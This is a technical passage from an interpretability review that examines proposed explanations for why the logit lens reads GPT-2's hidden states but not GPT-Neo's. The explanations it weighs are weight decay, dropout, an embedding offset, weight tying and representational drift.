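Billa found that the plain lens may be better than the tuned lens for choosing which layer to steer. Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to push it towards a chosen answer, and it works much better at some layers than at others. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the layer where the plain lens was most accurate gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect for four of five question types. The tuned lens found the best layer only for geography. But for three of the plain lens's four successes, Billa computed the steering vector from ten or fewer examples of the target answer. For the two question types with more than 50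 examples, the plain lens found the best layer for arithmetic and the tuned lens found it for geography.

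## Explanations for the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo

Researchers have suggested several reasons why the plain lens works on GPT-2 but not on GPT-Neo. Most of the evidence comes from inspecting one model's weights or comparing existing models. Inspecting weights can show that a model has an unusual feature, but that feature may not affect the lens. Comparing models can rule out a proposed cause if the lens works on a model that has it. But comparing GPT-2 with GPT-Neo can't isolate one cause, because they differ in training text, attention pattern and training settings.

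To isolate a cause, someone would have to train two models that differ in only one respect and run the lens on both. Nobody seems to have done this for any of the explanations below. The closest work is a controlled experiment on weight tying, but it measured the embedding matrix, not the lens's output.

### Weight decay

Residual connections and weight decay were the two parts of nostalgebraist's 2020 explanation. Residual connections can't account for the difference, because GPT-Neo has them too. The remaining candidate is weight decay, the training penalty that favours spreading computation over many blocks.

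GPT-Neo's training settings fit this explanation. The *GPTNeo example notebook*, EleutherAI's guide to training and running the models, sets weight decay to zero for both the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter versions. A settings file for a similar 1.3-billion-parameter model has a weight decay of 0.1, but that model uses global attention in every layer, so it isn't the released GPT-Neo. Without weight decay, there is less pressure during training to make many small changes instead of one large one. A model could then make a large change of form in its last block, which is roughly what the success of the final-block variant suggests.

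There is less evidence about whether GPT-2 was trained with weight decay. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper gives no value for it, and *interpreting GPT* relies on the observation that transformers are "usually" trained with it. EleutherAI's notebook also leaves out the smallest GPT-Neo, where the lens does worst. Even if GPT-2 was trained with weight decay and the smallest GPT-Neo was not, this would be only one of many differences between them.

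Another problem with the explanation is that gradual change should leave the early layers looking like the input, but in GPT-2 they don't. BLOOM and OPT-125M come closest to this pattern, but the lens fails on them, often returning the input token. So gradual change may not be enough to make the lens informative.

One could test part of the explanation without training anything by measuring how much each block changes the hidden state. If weight decay is responsible, the changes should be more uneven in GPT-Neo than in GPT-2.

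### Dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. In a November 2022 exchange on LessWrong, Arora recalled that GPT-Neo had been trained without dropout and suggested that this might be why the model was "weird". The recollection matches the settings in EleutherAI's notebook, where dropout is zero for the embeddings, attention and residual updates.

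Arora's argument was about backup heads, which are attention heads that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. Dropout might create them by training the model to cope with missing parts. Arora didn't say how this would affect the lens. Perhaps a model that has to cope with missing updates keeps its hidden states closer to a usable prediction throughout. However, this kind of dropout removes scattered values, while the lens removes every later block at once.

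Nanda expected the opposite, replying that training without dropout "makes it notably better", presumably meaning easier to interpret.

Another commenter had looked for backup behaviour in GPT-Neo, using ten random tokens followed by the same ten again. In the repeat, four heads in layer 6 attended to the token that had come after the current token's first occurrence. Disabling one of these heads made predictions worse, while disabling the other three made them better. But once that one head was disabled, disabling the other three made predictions worse, so they seem to have been compensating for it. The commenter had the impression that models trained without dropout still compensate, but less. This is some evidence that dropout isn't the only source of backup heads, but it doesn't test the lens.

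GPT-NeoX-20B, a later EleutherAI model, is a better comparison. Dropout was also zero in a run that branched off from its training, according to settings logged in *Igoro's group workspace*. Belrose and colleagues tested the plain lens on GPT-NeoX-20B and do not name it among the models where the lens struggles. This suggests that a lack of dropout alone doesn't break the lens, although it could still matter in combination with something else.

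### A constant offset in the embeddings

In the same exchange, Arora reported measuring the cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.960 in the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and 0.225 in the smallest GPT-2.

Nanda found the GPT-Neo figure hard to believe and thought only a massive constant offset, a vector common to all the embeddings, could explain it. A check confirmed this. The embeddings had an average norm (length) of 11.4, and their mean had a norm of 11. Nanda measured an average cosine similarity of 0.93 before subtracting the mean and 0.0024 after.

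These figures are consistent with each other. Write the embedding of token v as

```
e_v = m + d_v
```

where m is the mean and d_v is the part specific to that token. The token-specific parts have a typical norm of about √(11.4² − 11²), or 3, and the average cosine similarity should be about 11²/11.4², or 0.93, as Nanda found. The shared part is therefore nearly four times as long as the part that tells tokens apart.

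Nanda concluded that the embeddings look normal once the mean is removed. They are still somewhat related, though, with an average absolute similarity of 0.18, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors with 768 entries.

An offset in the unembedding matrix is harmless on its own. GPT-Neo ties its weights, according to Hugging Face, so the same vectors also score the output. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit of token v for a hidden state h is

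```
h · e_v = h · m + h · d_v
```

The term h · m is the same for every token, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The offset causes trouble only if the hidden state contains it as well. If h = m + x, where x is everything else in the hidden state, then

```
logit of v = (a number shared by all tokens) + m · d_v + x · d_v
```

Only the last term depends on both the text and the token. The term m · d_v raises or lowers each token's score by its own fixed amount, regardless of the text. Because m is so long, small differences between tokens along m have large effects on the scores. Suppose the lens decodes a token's untouched embedding, so that x is that token's own d vector. The token gets 3² = 9 points for matching itself. An unrelated token whose embedding extends one unit further along m gets 11 more points from m · d_v, so it ranks higher.

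This fits Arora's report that when GPT-Neo's embeddings are decoded directly, the top result is always the token with the largest embedding, not the input token as in GPT-2. If the offset persisted through the network, it could also produce the extremely unlikely tokens that Arora described at every layer before the last. The lens's layer normalisation wouldn't generally remove the offset, because that step subtracts the average of a single vector's entries, not the average vector over all tokens.

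But an offset in the embeddings doesn't prove there is one in the middle layers. The first block could subtract it, and later blocks could add their own offsets. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) measured anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to concentrate along a few directions, at each layer of various models. In GPT-style models, anisotropy was highest in the middle layers, so the embeddings are a poor guide to the hidden states there.

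A shared direction is also common in trained embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) notes that Mu and Viswanath described one in 2018, and finds that its strength varies greatly among recent models. GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next most anisotropic of the six models tested. If the lens fails because of an offset in the embeddings, GPT-OSS-120B would be a good model to test for another failure.

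A persistent offset could cause the average bias of 4 to 5 bits on GPT-Neo-2.7B, since it would favour the same tokens everywhere. But other things can cause such a bias, and Arora's measurement was on the 125-million-parameter model. A more direct test would replace each layer's average hidden state with the average final hidden state, then decode as usual. Belrose and colleagues describe a similar lens with only a learned constant, but their GPT-Neo results are for the full tuned lens. If the constant alone made the small GPT-Neo readable, that would strongly support the offset explanation.

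A lack of weight decay might explain why GPT-Neo has such a large offset. The mean accounts for about 93% of the sum of squares of the embedding weights, even though it cancels out of the output scores. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so it would tend to shrink the mean unless the mean served some other purpose in the model. This is only a guess, and it assumes that EleutherAI trained the smallest GPT-Neo without weight decay too.

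### The last block and weight tying

Nanda expected the last block to help by analogy with GPT-2, where the first block's MLP seems to act almost as part of the embedding, since removing it ruins performance while removing other MLPs does not. Nanda had medium confidence in this and had not checked every size of GPT-2. In GPT-Neo, the last block might instead act as part of the unembedding, converting a nearly finished prediction into output form.

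Nanda thought that weight tying made this more likely. A tied matrix has to provide useful inputs for the first block and score the final output. If one set of vectors can't do both well, the blocks at either end may have to translate between those vectors and the representations used in the middle layers. Arora added a second-hand report that probes could recover very good predictions from the middle layers of the larger GPT-Neo models, which would mean that the later blocks mostly convert those predictions into a form the output matrix can score.

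GPT-2 also ties its weights, so tying can't be the whole explanation. It could still contribute if the two jobs conflict more in GPT-Neo.

To study this conflict, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues compared the tied matrix of GPT-Neo-2.7B with the separate input and output matrices of Pythia-2.8B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026). Because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, they fitted a linear map between the matrices before measuring the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.637 with Pythia's output matrix and 0.507 with its input matrix. The gap was wider when they compared the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, with similarities of 0.719 for the output matrix and 0.525 for the input matrix.

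The likely reason is that the output side has more influence early in training. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B and recorded the gradients, which determine how the weights change. About 70% of the total gradient during the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. In the controlled experiment mentioned earlier, they trained the model for 10,000 steps with and without multiplying the input side's gradients by five. The larger gradients raised the tied matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix from 0.216 to 0.222 and lowered its similarity to an untied output matrix from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from only one run of each kind.

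The study also trained tuned lenses on tied and untied models. The table gives the input-layer KL divergence from the model's final output, in bits.

| Tied model | Untied model | Divergence, tied | Divergence, untied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | about 17 | about 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | about 25 | about 12 |

The tied model does worse in each pair, but the paired models also differ in other ways. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, and one Qwen model is twice the size of the other. GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, but in separate projects, and their designs differ.

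The GPT-Neo figure of 17 bits also looks too high for a well-trained lens. Guessing evenly among 50,257 tokens would give a divergence of at most log2(50,257), or 15.6 bits, and a tuned lens should do better just by learning which tokens are common. The GPT-Neo lens may not have finished training. A large offset in the embeddings could have slowed its training, in which case the 17 bits would partly reflect the offset rather than the effect of tying.

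Even at face value, these results don't explain much about the plain lens. The curves for GPT-Neo and Pythia start to converge around layer 10, but in the example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens output for GPT-Neo-2.7B stays unreadable until layer 21, even with the last block included. An input matrix that resembles the output matrix might even help the plain lens, because the residual stream would start out in coordinates close to those the lens uses. Lopardo and colleagues also didn't study GPT-2, so their results can't explain why the lens works on one tied model and fails on another.

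A simpler test of Nanda's suggestion would be to disable GPT-Neo's blocks one at a time. If the last block is effectively part of the unembedding, disabling it should do far more damage than disabling the block before it. In Pythia 6.9B, only the first block was crucial, but Pythia has separate input and output matrices, so Nanda's argument gives less reason to expect its last block to be special.

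### Outlier dimensions and drift

The last explanation is that the hidden states change form as they pass through the model. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift and discuss two versions of it.

One explanation involves outlier dimensions, also called rogue dimensions, which are a few entries of the hidden state that vary far more than the rest. They may appear at some layers but not others, and they can interfere with the lens through layer normalisation. Suppose a hidden state has 2,560 entries, as in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and all are about 1 in size except one that is 200. Normalisation divides the whole vector by about 4, so the ordinary entries shrink to a quarter of their size while the outlier is still about 49. If a later block normally removes the outlier before the model produces its output, the plain lens decodes a kind of vector that the unembedding matrix never receives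 when the model runs normally.

The other version is more gradual. The covariance matrix of a layer's hidden states records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Belrose and colleagues compared these matrices across the layers of Pythia 12B. Two outlier dimensions that first appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the matrices were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were. Belrose and colleagues add that the final layer's covariance often differs sharply from that of the layers before it, which could cause the plain lens to decode earlier hidden states incorrectly.

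These changes affect decoding. A tuned lens trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on nearby layers with a small loss of accuracy, but the loss grows as the layers' covariances become less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss is −0.78). Lenses also transfer worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

It is less clear that drift explains what happens in GPT-Neo. The covariance measurements are from Pythia 12B, and the paper does not name Pythia among the models on which the lens works poorly. Drift could explain the difference if it is greater in GPT-Neo than in GPT-2, but nobody seems to have compared the two. Covariance also ignores the average hidden state, so a model could have little drift by this measure and still be unreadable because of a constant offset.

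Even if GPT-Neo does turn out to drift more than GPT-2, that finding would mostly describe the failure more precisely. It would show what a better lens needs to correct, but not why training produced more drift in GPT-Neo.
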